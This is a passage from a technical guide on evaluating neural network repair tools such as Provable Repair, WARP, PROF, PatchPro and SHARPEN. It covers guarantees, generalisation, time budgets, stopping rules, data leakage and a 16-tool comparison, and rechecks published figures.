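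The third check looks for where the repair stops working. It uses shifted inputs, which differ from the guiding set in a known way, such as thicker fog or larger pixel changes. Hsu and colleagues sorted 1,207 new adversarial texts by the distance between DistilBERT's internal representation of each text and that of the nearest guiding text. The repaired model got 88% of the 49 texts in one of the closest groups right, but only 47% of the 111 farthest. The average of 69% is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on texts unlike the guiding ones.

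Last come unrelated inputs, on which the evaluator measures drawdown. They should include kinds of input that the tool had no instruction to preserve.

For all four checks, a targeted search for remaining failures can reveal more than a random sample. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* reports an example from a model that predicts whether people are creditworthy. After fine-tuning, the model looked fairer between men and women on randomly generated inputs, where the share with unfair predictions fell from 7.4% to 3.0%. But a tool that searches for unfair predictions found almost six times as many in the fine-tuned model as in the original. On the real dataset, the unfair share rose from 2.6% to 4.3%.

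### How Provable Repair becomes a linear program

Some tools offer a mathematical guarantee that covers part of this ground. The method that Sotoudeh and Thakur call Provable Repair splits the network into two copies, as described earlier, and changes one layer of the copy that computes the values. For an input x, the repaired output is then

N′(x) = N(x) + JₓΔ

Δ is the list of weight changes, and Jₓ is a table of how much each output changes per unit change in each weight. In an ordinary network, this formula is only an approximation for small changes. Splitting the network makes the formula exact for changes of any size.

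Each requirement on the output becomes a set of inequalities. A classifier labels a photograph a fox squirrel, for example, only if the squirrel score is higher than every other score. The classifier in the experiment with 752 photographs had nine classes, so each photograph contributes eight inequalities, for a total of 6,016. Because the inequalities are linear in Δ, a standard linear programming solver can find the Δ that satisfies all of them with the smallest total change, or with the smallest maximum change to any one weight.

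The solver can also prove that no change to the chosen layer would work. Of the ten layers that Sotoudeh and Thakur tried on the 752 photographs, seven could be repaired, two could not, and the solver ran out of time on one.

Any repaired network the method returns gets all the guiding inputs right by construction, so a score of 100% on them does not show how well the repair generalises. It is more useful to measure how often the solver finds a repair and how the repaired network does on other inputs. The smallest change in weights also does not guarantee the smallest change in behaviour. With 400 guiding photographs, repairs to early layers could cause much more drawdown than repairs to later ones, although each was the smallest possible for its layer.

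### Guarantees on points and on regions

A guarantee on points covers only the listed inputs. For example, the smallest repair of the tiny network from the introduction changed the output to −0.8 for the input 0.5 and to −0.2 for the input 1.5, as required. But between 0 and 1 the repaired network's output is −1.6x, so just below x = 1 it is close to −1.6, compared with about −1 before the repair. This is further from the outputs permitted at either point than the original output was.

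A guarantee on a region covers every input in it. Suppose the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for all inputs from 0.5 to 1.5. The network's graph consists of straight lines that meet at x = 1, and a straight line stays within the limits if both its ends do. The solver therefore only has to check 0.5, 1 and 1.5. It checks 1 from both sides because the repaired output may jump there. The smallest repair is a single change, Δ₂ = −0.2, which gives outputs of −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7 at the three points.

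The same reasoning works for larger networks if their neurons use functions made of straight pieces. But the number of corners to check grows quickly with the number of dimensions, and Sotoudeh and Thakur in practice could handle only one- or two-dimensional regions. Their aircraft network has five inputs, so they repaired it on ten flat slices through the space of possible situations. The guarantee covers only situations on those slices, though there are infinitely many of them. Of 5,466 failures from outside the slices, the repair fixed 94.7% and left 290.

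In another experiment, they repaired a classifier of handwritten digits that did badly in fog. The guiding regions were 100 lines, each running from a clear image to its foggy version through every intermediate amount of fog. They tested the repairs on 10,000 foggy digits and measured the loss of accuracy on clear ones. They fine-tuned on individual images from the same lines.

| Method | Accuracy on foggy digits | Points lost on clear digits |
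|---|---|---|
| No repair | 19.5% | 0 |
| Provable Repair, layer 2 | 62.4% | 2.4 |
| Provable Repair, layer 3 | 65.5% | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 57.2% | 31.4 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 79.5% | 3.2 |

With the better learning rate, fine-tuning generalised much better than Provable Repair and did little harm. But fine-tuning is unreliable. With the other learning rate and 50 lines, it failed to find a repair and left a classifier that did little better than guessing. Provable Repair also did slightly better with only ten lines. A guarantee on the guiding regions is therefore valuable when those regions matter in themselves, but it does not ensure the best performance beyond them.

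The difference between repairing points and repairing regions matters most when someone is searching for failures. Chi and colleagues used Provable Repair to correct networks' errors on adversarial digits, treating each image as an individual point. The repaired networks classified all the guiding images correctly, along with between 22% and 92% of other altered versions. The researchers then attacked these networks with AutoAttack, a program that searches for changes that cause errors. Under attack, the networks correctly classified at most 2.5% of the original images in any experiment, and usually none.

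### WARP and the inputs it preserves

WARP, a tool by Hsu and colleagues, extends guarantees on individual inputs to text classifiers. It changes the second-to-last layer, which has far more weights than the last and so gives more freedom to find a repair. For each text that guides the repair, the correct class's score must exceed every other class's score by at least 1.0. WARP also receives a "remain set" of texts that the model already classifies correctly, for which the required margin is at least 0.3.

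WARP does not split the network, so its inequalities are only approximately correct. It solves them, recalculates them for the new weights and repeats. Like Provable Repair, it finishes only when all the guiding texts meet the requirement, which took four to six rounds. The remain set has a weaker guarantee, and in one experiment 14 of its 800 texts fell slightly short of the required lead, though the model still classified them correctly.

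The results for DistilBERT show what happened on other texts. The LoRA runs adapted only the layer that WARP changes:

| Task and method | Guiding texts right | Ordinary texts right | New adversarial texts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, original | 5.6% | 98.2% | 22.3% |
| Reviews, LoRA | 75.9% | 97.5% | 56.7% |
| Reviews, full fine-tuning | 100% | 93.6% | 50.2% |
| Reviews, WARP | 100% | 91.4% | 69.0% |
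| RTE, original | 0% | 99.2% | 37.4% |
| RTE, LoRA | 62.7% | 97.0% | 32.3% |
| RTE, full fine-tuning | 100% | 80.8% | 36.3% |
| RTE, WARP | 100% | 83.8% | 44.1% |

WARP generalised best on both tasks. BERT gave similar results, classifying 64.7% of new adversarial texts correctly on reviews and 47.9% on RTE. The RTE scores are still below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, because the benchmark consists of texts that such models tend to misclassify.

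WARP damages ordinary behaviour more than the word "guaranteed" might suggest. Hsu and colleagues chose ordinary texts that the model got right after a short preparatory training step, so WARP's scores mean that it broke 8.6% of the ordinary reviews and 16.2% of the ordinary RTE texts. LoRA corrected fewer adversarial reviews but broke far fewer ordinary ones, so it might be the better choice if attacks are rare.

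The ordinary texts also came from the same sources as the remain set. For the review task, both were Yelp reviews, but the model was originally trained on film reviews. The 91.4% therefore measures how well WARP preserved behaviour on text similar to the examples it was given to preserve. Accuracy on film reviews could have fallen further.

The remain set turned out to be essential. Hsu and colleagues varied its size on the review task and kept the 108 guiding texts the same:

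| Texts in remain set | Ordinary texts right | New adversarial texts right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 79.5% |
| 50 | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| 200 | 79.8% | 72.0% |
| 800 | 91.4% | 69.0% |
| 2,400 | 95.8% | 64.3% |

Without a remain set, the model got almost every ordinary review wrong. This is much worse than guessing, so the model must have learned to give the opposite answer. A reversed classifier satisfies all the requirements, because the model had got every guiding text wrong. Reversal also explains the high score on adversarial texts. After the preparatory step, the model got 20.9% of them right, so reversing every answer would give 79.1%, almost exactly the score Hsu and colleagues measured. The collapse was less complete on RTE, where the model got 15% of ordinary texts right.

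An evaluator who tested only unseen inputs with the same fault would have ranked the reversed classifier first. The check on unrelated inputs exposes its flaw. The table also shows a trade-off in the size of the remain set. The evaluator has to choose that size before the final test, because using these scores to choose it would turn the test texts into validation data.

For each guiding text, WARP also calculates a distance within which no change to the model's internal representation of the text can alter the label. This guaranteed distance is too short to cover realistic attacks. In the review task with DistilBERT, only five of the 1,207 new adversarial texts lay within 20 times the guaranteed distance of a guiding text. When Hsu and colleagues made random changes of increasing size, half of the repaired texts kept their labels until the changes reached about 25 times that distance. The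 guarantee is true but very cautious, and accuracy on new attacks still has to be measured.

### PROF and groups of similar people

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* introduces PROF, a tool that gives guarantees of individual fairness over regions of inputs. A prediction about a person is unfair in this sense if changing only a protected attribute, such as gender, race or age, would change the prediction. PROF takes 100 people from the training data and considers every variant of each person that differs only in the protected attribute. In a broader version, the variants may also differ slightly in another attribute, for example by working one hour more or less a week.

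PROF trains the earlier layers to give similar internal values to all variants of a person. It then calculates limits that must contain those values, and uses a solver to find the smallest change to the last layer that gives all variants the same prediction. The limits are somewhat wider than necessary, so the solver may change the layer more than needed, but the repair covers every variant.

The researchers tested PROF on nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Among the people whose data guided the repair, the average share with unfair predictions fell from 9.2% to zero, as the method guarantees. It fell from about 10% to 0.43% in the full datasets, and from 4.8% to 0.33% on 100,000 randomly generated inputs. The best competing method left 3.0% in the full datasets and 1.3% on the random inputs. PROF lowered accuracy by 2.27 percentage points on average, while simple fine-tuning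 lowered it by 1.81 but left much more unfairness.

The full datasets include the 100 people used to guide the repair, but this hardly affects the result because most of the datasets are much larger. The choice of average affects it more. The reported 96% reduction depends heavily on two cases involving age, where unfairness was common at first and almost disappeared. Averaging the nine separate reductions gives 89%. For race in an income dataset, the unfair share fell only from 4.15% to 1.48%, a 64% reduction.

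Targeted searches again revealed more than random inputs did. Across all the datasets, including cases with two protected attributes, four search tools found 5% to 16% as many unfair predictions after PROF's repairs as before. But for race in the income dataset, one of the tools still found 74% as many. A low rate of unfair predictions on random inputs therefore does not mean that unfair cases are hard to find.

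### Patches that depend on the original prediction

Chi and colleagues' own tool, PatchPro, leaves the original network unchanged and adds small networks, called patches, beside it. Each patch belongs to one guiding image and covers a region containing every version of that image in which no pixel changes by more than a set limit. When an input falls within a patch's region, the repaired model adds that patch's output to the original network's output. PatchPro trains each patch until a verification program can prove that no image in its region gets the wrong label.

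On the digit classifiers, PatchPro corrected all the guiding images and caused no drawdown, and the repaired classifiers withstood every attack that AutoAttack made within the guaranteed regions. Calculating the region exactly would take too long for larger networks, so PatchPro estimates it from a sample of attacks. These repairs have no formal guarantee, but AutoAttack still found no failures around the guiding images.

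The attacks on other images seem to have had no effect on four larger networks after the repair. Between 64% and 93% of test images withstood attack, compared with at most 7.3% for the best competing method. The repair's figures exactly equal the networks' accuracy on unaltered images.

The likely reason is how PatchPro chooses patches for a new image. It applies the patches trained for the class that the original network predicts for the unaltered image, and uses the same patches for every altered version. If the original network recognises the unaltered image as a cat, all its altered versions receive patches that favour "cat". The test therefore relies on the system already having the right prediction for the unaltered image. In real use, an attacker may submit only an altered image that the original network misclassifies, and PatchPro could then apply patches that favour the wrong class.

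Chi and colleagues acknowledge that misclassified inputs can receive unsuitable patches, and suggest a separate method to detect adversarial images and recover their true class. A fair test would give the whole system only the altered images and count the detector's mistakes as repair failures.

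## Setting time budgets and stopping rules

A repair tool can almost always try another change, so the evaluator has to decide how much time each attempt may take and when it must stop. These limits can determine which tool looks best, because one tool may improve a model quickly and then stall, while another starts slowly but ends with a better repair.

### What a budget can count

| Budget | Tools it tends to favour | Cost it can hide |
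|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Tools that can use many processors at once | Price of the hardware |
| Candidate evaluations | Tools that do a lot of work before proposing a change | Time spent finding the fault |
| Model runs, each on one input | Solvers that calculate a change from a few runs | Solver time |
| Labelled inputs | Tools that compare the model with another model | Computing time |
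| Hardware, such as memory | Tools that change a small part of the model | Running time |

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, introduce SHARPEN, a tool that can remove backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden flaw that makes a classifier give a label chosen by an attacker whenever an image contains a certain mark. SHARPEN has a limit on candidate evaluations, but Sun and colleagues also timed it against five other tools. These are the seconds each tool spent on locating the fault and then on repairing it, for two of the three classifiers:

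| Tool | VGG13, small images | VGG16, larger images |
|---|---|---|
| SHARPEN | 8 + 24 | 12 + 169 |
| IR | 4 + 8 | 1,196 + 305 |
| INNER | 226 + 146 | 389 + 229 |
| APRNN | 0 + 315 | 0 + 1,447 |
| AI-Lancet | 3,228 + 0 | 811 + 0 |
| CARE | 43 + 466 | 34,324 + 5,543 |

A budget that counted only the repair step would omit 86% of CARE's time on VGG16 and all of AI-Lancet's. Average times can also mislead. CARE took 170 times as long as SHARPEN on average across the three classifiers, but most of that gap comes from VGG16. On VGG13, CARE took 16 times as long as SHARPEN, and IR was faster than both.

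The times also don't account for SHARPEN's need for a clean version of the classifier from before the attack, which it compares with the faulty one to locate a backdoor. An engineer may not have the clean version, and one who does could often use it instead of repairing the faulty one.

People's time is easy to leave out as well. When Kim and colleagues timed fault localisation in 2025, GPT-4 took about 15 seconds per fault and DeepFD about 271. But these times exclude preparation and processing of the results, and a researcher had to match GPT-4's answers to fault types by hand. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) counts human attention as a resource alongside tokens, computing, tools and elapsed time. It also suggests dividing the total cost by the number of accepted changes, so that the cost per accepted change includes rejected attempts.

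Rejected attempts can take up most of the repair time. Nakagawa and colleagues used 660 runs to look for a repair that made no right answers wrong. If one run took five minutes, the search would take 55 hours. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), which studies how to choose an AI agent for software maintenance, separates the budget for trial runs from the budget for using the chosen agent. The same separation makes sense for model repair if the settings found in one search also work for later models. Otherwise, each new model needs its own search, and the search time counts as part of the repair time.

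Hardware limits can make a slow tool fail. In the comparison by You and colleagues, the tool 3M-DNN ran out of memory on a network with 249 layers, so its failure there depends partly on the machine. A limit on the number of labels would favour HybridRepair, another tool in that comparison, which selects the unlabelled images most worth labelling.

### Attempts that run out of time

Leaving unfinished attempts out of the average repair time usually favors the tool that fails most often. Suppose tool A repairs four of ten models in ten minutes each and reaches a two-hour limit on the other six, while tool B repairs all ten in 40 minutes each. Averaging only the finished runs gives ten minutes for A and 40 for B. Counting each timeout as 120 minutes raises A's average to 76 minutes, which is still too low because the unfinished repairs would have taken an unknown amount of time beyond the limit.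 The SAT Competition, a contest for programs that solve logic problems, counts a timeout as twice the limit, which would give A an average of 148 minutes. Any such penalty is arbitrary, so reporting the share of models repaired within the limit separately from the time those repairs took is clearer.

In Kim and colleagues' 2025 results, AutoTrainer's success rate depends heavily on which faults are counted. At a budget of 20 times the faulty model's training time, it produced results for only 15 of the 30 faults. It ran out of time on two, found no symptoms to treat in four, and does not support the nine in which the model predicts a number instead of a class. It significantly improved ten models, which is 67% of the faults for which it produced a result, 48% of the 21 faults of a type it supports, and 33% of all 30. Random search improved 17 of the 30, or 57%, so counting only the faults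 for which AutoTrainer produced a result would wrongly rank it above random search.

Kim and colleagues (2023) compared success rates only on cases where every tool could run. This treats the tools equally, but it limits the comparison to faults that the most restricted tool can run on. The researchers also dropped four faults, in a speaker recognition model and a self-driving model, because a single experiment would have taken more than 48 hours. The study therefore gives little evidence about models that are slow to train, for which a quick repair would be most valuable.

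If the evaluator measures disagreement instead of time, a timed-out attempt should get the score of the last version the tool accepted, or of the original model if it accepted none. For example, the average disagreement after repair across FetaFix's 15 conversions was 0.15% on ImageNetV2, but it would fall to 0.07% without the one conversion the tool could not repair.

Evaluators should also count timeouts separately from other failures, because only timeouts might disappear with a larger budget. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) tested three coding agents that write software tests. Raising the limit to 600 seconds substantially increased the share of tests that ran, which means that a lack of time caused many of the earlier failures. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) raised the limits on a set of command-line tasks until most agents had few timeouts. Most of the remaining failures were on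 tasks that the agents could not solve even with plenty of time.

*AgentSLABench* (2026) penalises successes that go over budget instead of counting them as failures. This suits cases where a late repair is still useful.

### Plotting progress against the budget

A single limit gives a score at only one point, and *Benchmarks as Software* found that changing the limit could change which agents appeared efficient. A progress curve avoids this problem. The evaluator saves the model whenever the tool accepts a change, and afterwards measures each version's disagreement with the reference and its accuracy on images that did not guide the repair. Plotting both against the budget used shows when the repair stopped helping and whether accuracy fell.

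The horizontal axis has to include time spent on rejected changes. It should also show what the tool used rather than its budget, because many tools finish early. In *Executable but Unfaithful*, for example, one agent used almost no extra tokens on Python tasks when it had more time. Plots for FetaFix show disagreement after each repair cycle, but cycles can differ in length, so these plots are not a good guide to how long repair takes.

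*FC-SWE* (2026) reports such a curve for a language model that solves software engineering tasks, with up to 11 attempts at each task:

| Attempts allowed | Tokens used per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.36 million | 27.9% |
| 2 | 4.06 million | 36.3% |
| 4 | 6.98 million | 48.1% |
| 10 | 13.57 million | 60.5% |
| 11 | 14.51 million | 61.1% |

The second attempt uses about 0.2 million tokens per task for each percentage point gained, and the eleventh uses about 1.6 million. Evaluators can also use the curve to compare how many tokens different models need to reach a similar result. A version of the model with extra training solved 48.5% of tasks with 3.29 million tokens per task, less than half what the original needed to solve 48.1%.

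However, this curve depends on a very good stopping rule. With a limit of two attempts, the average is 1.72, as expected if only the 72.1% of tasks that failed the first time got a second attempt. Attempts therefore stopped once the benchmark's own check passed, and a user would rarely have such a reliable check.

An agent's own tests are a poor guide to whether its repair worked. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, 2026) examined 3,000 program repair attempts. For the two commercial agents, 81% to 100% of failed repairs had passed the tests the agent ran itself. Forbidding these agents to run code lowered their success rate by only 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

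A model that leads at one time budget can fall behind at a larger one. In *Towards Automated Deep Learning*, Zela, Klein and colleagues (2018) searched for good network designs with three hours of training each. After three hours, a design from outside the search did slightly better than the one they found, but it did worse with large budgets. An evaluator who tested only one budget would have missed this change.

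### What different stopping rules return

Suppose a tool repairs a converted copy of the example classifier by training it to imitate its source. The evaluator measures progress every 20 minutes on 5,000 guiding images and 5,000 validation images:

| Minutes | Disagreement on guiding images | Disagreement on validation images | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 81.0% |
| 20 | 4.0% | 4.6% | 83.4% |
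| 40 | 4.0% | 4.6% | 83.4% |
| 60 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 84.9% |
| 80 | 0.6% | 3.2% | 84.6% |
| 100 | 0% | 3.9% | 84.0% |

Five common rules would end this repair at different times:

| Stopping rule | Stops after | Guiding disagreements left | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agreement on guiding images | 100 minutes | 0 | 84.0% |
| Disagreement of 1% or less on guiding images | 80 minutes | 30 | 84.6% |
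| No progress for 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 200 | 83.4% |
| Time limit of 50 minutes | 50 minutes | 200 | 83.4% |
| Fall in validation accuracy, then return to the best version | 80 minutes | 75 | 84.9% |

Requiring full agreement can make a tool overfit the guiding images, even though full agreement is a natural goal for an exact conversion. The fine-tuning method that overfitted in the tests by Ishimoto and colleagues used this kind of rule. Full agreement may also be impossible if the model's outputs vary between runs. A tolerance avoids both problems if it is at least as large as the noise floor.

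Sun and colleagues consider a repair successful if it brings the fault below a threshold without reducing accuracy by more than a set amount. However, SHARPEN continues after meeting these conditions until it has used all its candidate evaluations, then returns the candidate with the best score.

Developers often stop ordinary training when validation accuracy falls, a practice called early stopping. It protects against overfitting because the validation images do not directly determine the weight changes. Here it returns the version from 60 minutes, which has 150 disagreements on the validation images, while the version with full agreement on the guiding images has 195. However, the 60-minute version still has 75 known disagreements on the guiding images that the tool could have removed. If some of those are dangerous mistakes, such as misreading a stop sign, the engineer may prefer to continue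 and accept more errors on other images.

A small fall in accuracy can also be due to chance. If a repair has no real effect, nearly half of all checks will show a fall, so a tool that stops at the first one will often stop too early. The evaluator can require a fall larger than a set margin, or several falls in a row, before the tool stops. The final score still has to come from the test set.

The last option is to withdraw the repair and restore the original model. For example, if the engineer needs at most 2% disagreement on the validation images, none of the versions in the table is good enough. Withdrawal is also a useful safeguard for tools that do not judge a repair by its accuracy, such as AutoTrainer, which continues until it no longer detects symptoms of bad training. In the 2023 study by Kim and colleagues, AutoTrainer reduced the average accuracy of one faulty news classifier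 from 30% to 12%. Comparing the final model with the original would have prevented this loss.

### FetaFix's limits

Louloudakis and colleagues gave FetaFix two hours for each conversion and stopped it after three unsuccessful iterations, meaning iterations that did not reduce disagreement.

Whether three is enough depends on how often an attempt succeeds. If each attempt helps with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the chance that the first three all fail is

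0.7³ = 0.343

The tool would therefore give up before making any progress in 34% of cases. Reducing this risk below 5% would take a limit of nine failures. The risk of stopping too early is higher when a model needs several improvements. If the count resets after each success, the chance of making four improvements before three failures in a row is (1 − 0.343)⁴, or about 19%.

Repeated failure is evidence that the tool can't repair the fault. Suppose the tool can't repair half of all faults, and each attempt at the other half succeeds with probability 0.3. The first attempt then has a 15% chance of success. After three failures, the chance that the fault is repairable falls from 50% to about 26%, and the next attempt has only an 8% chance of success. Continuing may still be worthwhile if each attempt takes little time.

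These calculations do not apply directly to FetaFix, because Louloudakis and colleagues do not define an iteration exactly. It can hardly be a single change, since their tables list dozens of rejected changes in some conversions. In converting ResNet101 from Keras to PyTorch, FetaFix found 72 differences in layer settings and repaired none. Correcting the preprocessing alone removed every disagreement, so a tool that stopped at full agreement would have had no reason to try the other changes. To reproduce the experiment, another researcher would need to know whether an iteration covers one change, one layer or a whole pass through the model, and whether a success resets the count.

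The two-hour limit probably had little effect, because the results were the same on a laptop, which could presumably do less work in two hours than the server. The conversions that still had disagreements also seem to have had other obstacles, such as layers the tool could not match. An evaluator could check this by repeating the experiment with longer limits and more failures allowed.

### Faults that a tool must repair together

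A greedy acceptance rule like FetaFix's saves time and prevents the measured disagreement from rising, but it can block a repair that needs two changes.

Suppose a conversion introduces two faults. An extra step adds a border to the wrong sides of the image, and the next layer has lost the setting that would add the border correctly. The disagreement rates might be:

| | Border setting missing | Border setting restored |
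|---|---|---|
| Extra step present | 20% | 30% |
| Extra step removed | 35% | 0% |

Removing only the extra step leaves the image without a border, and restoring only the setting gives it two. Either change alone increases disagreement, so the tool rejects it and stops at 20%, although making both changes would solve the problem. More attempts would not help if the tool kept trying one change at a time.

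Testing pairs of changes would find this repair, but the number of pairs grows quickly. With 72 possible changes there are 2,556 pairs, which would take about seven hours at ten seconds each. Combining only changes that engineers know belong together takes less time. For example, Louloudakis and colleagues note that removing a separate border step requires adding a border setting to the next layer.

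Another solution is to let the tool change many values at once. SHARPEN's search method, CMA-ES, creates groups of candidates that each change all the selected weights. It uses the best candidates to estimate which changes work well together, then produces more candidates with similar combinations. A candidate can therefore succeed even if each of its changes would do harm alone. This method requires more evaluations, and the evaluator still has to check that the final combination is better than the original model.

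### The 2023 study of architecture repair

In 2023, Kim and colleagues tested whether tools could repair programs that train poor models because of badly chosen settings. They compared AutoTrainer with HEBO and BOHB, which use the results of earlier trials to predict which settings will work well. As a baseline, they used random search, which does not use earlier results.

The budgets were 10, 20 and 50 times the training time of the faulty model. Relative budgets make it possible to combine results from models of different sizes, but they can disadvantage repairs that need longer training. If a developer has set the training time to a tenth of what the model needs, the smallest budget allows only one full training run. The researchers ran each tool ten times and used half of the test data to guide the search and the other half for the final score.

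Random search found a significant improvement for 14 faults at the smallest budget, 17 at the middle budget and 23 at the largest. At the middle budget, AutoTrainer's median improvement rate was 0.18, about a third of random search's. HEBO did slightly better than random search only at the largest budget. Kim and colleagues suggest that the advanced methods did worse than in earlier tests because they had to tune about 15 settings on average instead of six.

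AutoTrainer gained little from more time because it had few remedies to try. But it could be very effective when a remedy suited the fault. It raised one faulty digit classifier from 11% to 99% accuracy, while random search reached 43% on average at the middle budget. The hardest cases for the search methods were three faulty CIFAR-10 classifiers with 27 settings each. Random search, HEBO and BOHB did not improve any of them at the middle budget.

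The 2025 study by Kim and colleagues added GPT models, which propose new settings without a search. Each proposal required one request and one training run, so the search budgets did not apply. The GPT models significantly improved 28 of the 30 models and brought all three CIFAR-10 classifiers to 68% or 69% accuracy, close to the 70% of the known fix. However, a search still did better on some real faults. In one case, random search raised accuracy from 28% to 57%, while GPT-4 reached 34% and the known fix 35%. In another, where the model predicted a number, BOHB reduced the average error from 7.20 to 0.49, and GPT-4 only to 4.16.

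## Comparing repair tools on equal terms

Researchers who introduce a repair tool usually choose their own models, faults and data, so readers cannot compare the published scores directly. For example, Apricot, which trains extra networks to work out better weights, was originally tested only on CIFAR-10, and GenMuNN, which makes random changes to suspicious weights, only on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In a study presented at a software engineering conference in 2026, You and colleagues ran 16 tools on the same five image classifiers.

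### Sixteen tools and five classifiers

You et al. found 36 repair methods in the literature. They dropped one because of its age and 19 because they could not reproduce or adapt them. The comparison therefore covers only tools that other people can run, and these may well be better than the rest.

| Dataset | Images | Network (layers) | Accuracy before repair | Test images | Wrong before repair |
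|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digits | LeNet5 (8) | 97.90% | 5,000 | 105 |
| UTKFace | Faces | FaceNet (11) | 90.33% | 1,976 | 191 |
| CIFAR10 | Objects | VGG16 (42) | 86.22% | 5,000 | 689 |
| CIFAR10S | Objects, some without colour | ResNet18 (69) | 65.54% | 10,000 | 3,446 |
| ImageNet | Objects in 1,000 classes | DenseNet121 (249) | 71.70% | 25,000 | 7,075 |

You and colleagues kept the guiding, validation and test images separate, as described earlier, and ran every tool three times on each classifier.

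For ImageNet, the researchers used a pre-trained network and drew the 50,000 validation images from ImageNet's training data, which had presumably been used to train it. Classifiers tend to do better on images they were trained on, so the validation set is a poor guide to which repaired version will do best on new images. The test images do not have this problem.

### Leakage in an earlier evaluation

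Data leakage occurs when information about the scoring images reaches the tool or the person choosing the repair. You and colleagues cite two earlier evaluations with this risk. One is in *DeepRepair* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a tool that copies the look of failing images, such as blur or fog, onto the training images and then trains the network further.

To test it, they damaged the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity, which produced 50,000 images for each kind of damage. They randomly picked 1,000 of the images that the classifier got wrong to guide the repair and used the rest for the score. A photograph of a cat in light fog could therefore guide the repair while the same photograph in thick fog counted towards the score.

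The overlap can be large. One of the networks, WideResNet, got 5,515 of the brightened images wrong. Suppose that it failed on all five versions of a photograph and that one of them is in the scoring set. The chance that at least one of the other four is in the guiding set is about

1 − (4,515 / 5,515)⁴ = 55%

For random (Gaussian) noise, where the network got 24,026 images wrong, the same calculation gives 16%.

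Leakage can also favour the methods a new tool is compared with. DeepRepair uses only the visual style of the guiding images, but several of the methods that Yu and colleagues compared it with trained on the images themselves. Those methods had more opportunity to memorise photographs that reappeared in the scoring set, so the comparison may understate DeepRepair's lead over them.

Yu and colleagues also chose each starting network by its accuracy on the test set, then used the same test set to check whether repairs reduced accuracy on ordinary images. That choice makes the starting accuracy look slightly too high, so even a harmless repair might seem to lower it.

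### Repairs and side effects

You and colleagues report these averages for the three types of tool:

| Type of tool | Repair rate | Relative change in accuracy | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level (6 tools) | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Neuron-level (8 tools) | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |
| Layer-level (2 tools) | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |

Model-level tools repaired the most errors, but they also broke the most correct answers. Editable Training, which retrains a network so that later corrections do less damage, is an extreme case. On CIFAR10S, it repaired 36.49% of the errors, or about 1,257 images, but misclassified about 1,240 images that had been classified correctly. Accuracy hardly changed, although a quarter of the test images switched between right and wrong.

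Only FSGMix, GenMuNN and VERE never lowered average accuracy on any dataset where they ran. But a tool could meet this standard by leaving the model alone. GenMuNN repaired nothing on four of the five datasets, and VERE ran only on CIFAR10, where it repaired 0.53% of the errors, or about four images.

Of the 63 combinations of tool and dataset that produced a usable model, You and colleagues count 11 in which the tool repaired more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy. Ten of these involved model-level tools. A recount of the published results gives 12, seven of them on MNIST. The MNIST network makes 105 errors on the test set, so a tool can pass the 5% threshold by correcting six, compared with 354 on ImageNet.

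The effects on robustness varied widely. On MNIST, an attack that fooled the original network about 80% of the time succeeded 23% of the time after repair by Apricot and 16% after repair by Editable Training. But Apricot made the face classifier slightly easier to fool. HUDD, which retrains the network on representative failures, reduced robustness on every dataset.

To assess fairness, the researchers measured how much the rates of true and false positives differed between two groups. The groups differ by race in UTKFace, while in CIFAR10S they are colour and colourless photographs, which are only a stand-in for groups of people. The neuron-level tool INNER reduced the difference by 34% on UTKFace and 8% on CIFAR10S. In absolute terms, however, the reduction was nearly four times as large on CIFAR10S, where the difference fell from 0.319 to 0.293, as on UTKFace, where it fell from 0.020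 to 0.013. The layer-level tool 3M-DNN had the worst result, increasing the difference by 44% in one case.

You et al. conclude that current tools work better on small models. Apricot repaired 74% of the errors on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR10S, and it ruined the ImageNet network. Arachne's repair rate fell from 5.4% on CIFAR10 to 0.3% on ImageNet. However, HUDD's largest accuracy gain, about 5%, was on CIFAR10S, which has the second-largest network. Each network was also tested on only one dataset, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of a larger network from that of harder images or more classes. Repairing networks of several sizes on the same dataset would be a better test. Since all five tasks are image classification, the results are weak evidence about models that generate text.

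### Checking the published figures

The formula that You and colleagues print for the repair rate divides the number of repaired images by all test images. That cannot be what they calculated. The MNIST network gets only 2.10% of its test images wrong, so by this formula no tool could score more than 2.10%, but the published rate for Apricot is 73.97%. Dividing by the number of errors instead gives a consistent result:

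0.7397 × 2.10 − 0.39 = 1.16 percentage points

The first term is the share of test images that Apricot repaired, and 0.39% is its negative flip rate. The published accuracy rose by 1.18% in relative terms, or 1.16 percentage points.

The formula for attack success has a similar error. It counts only images the network classifies correctly without an attack and divides by all test images, so the result can't exceed the network's accuracy. Yet on CIFAR10S, the published rates are mostly between 67% and 81%, while accuracy is about 65%. The researchers probably divided by the number of correctly classified images.

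The same arithmetic can expose errors in individual results. HybridRepair's published negative flip rate on CIFAR10S is 34.27%, which would mean that it broke more than half of the right answers. But it repaired 6.78% of the errors, or 2.34% of all images, and its accuracy fell by only 0.44 points, so it must have broken about 2.8% of all images. The published average repair rate for model-level tools, 14.82%, also looks wrong. Averaging within each dataset and then across datasets gives 17.8% for these tools, although the same method reproduces the published 7.32% and 5.99% for the other two types. The three types rank in the same order with either figure.

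A more serious problem is that the tools may not have started from equally robust networks. The researchers publish each attack success rate after repair along with its relative change, so a reader can calculate the rate before repair. On CIFAR10S, it was 88.0% for Editable Training but 75.4% for Apricot, although both tools were supposed to repair the same network. The starting values calculated from the fairness results, in contrast, are the same for every tool checked. One possible cause is that the researchers converted some models from TensorFlow to PyTorch. They checked that performance had not changed, but two copies with the same accuracy can differ in robustness. Measured against a common starting rate of 80%, Editable Training's improvement would be 16% instead of the published 24%.

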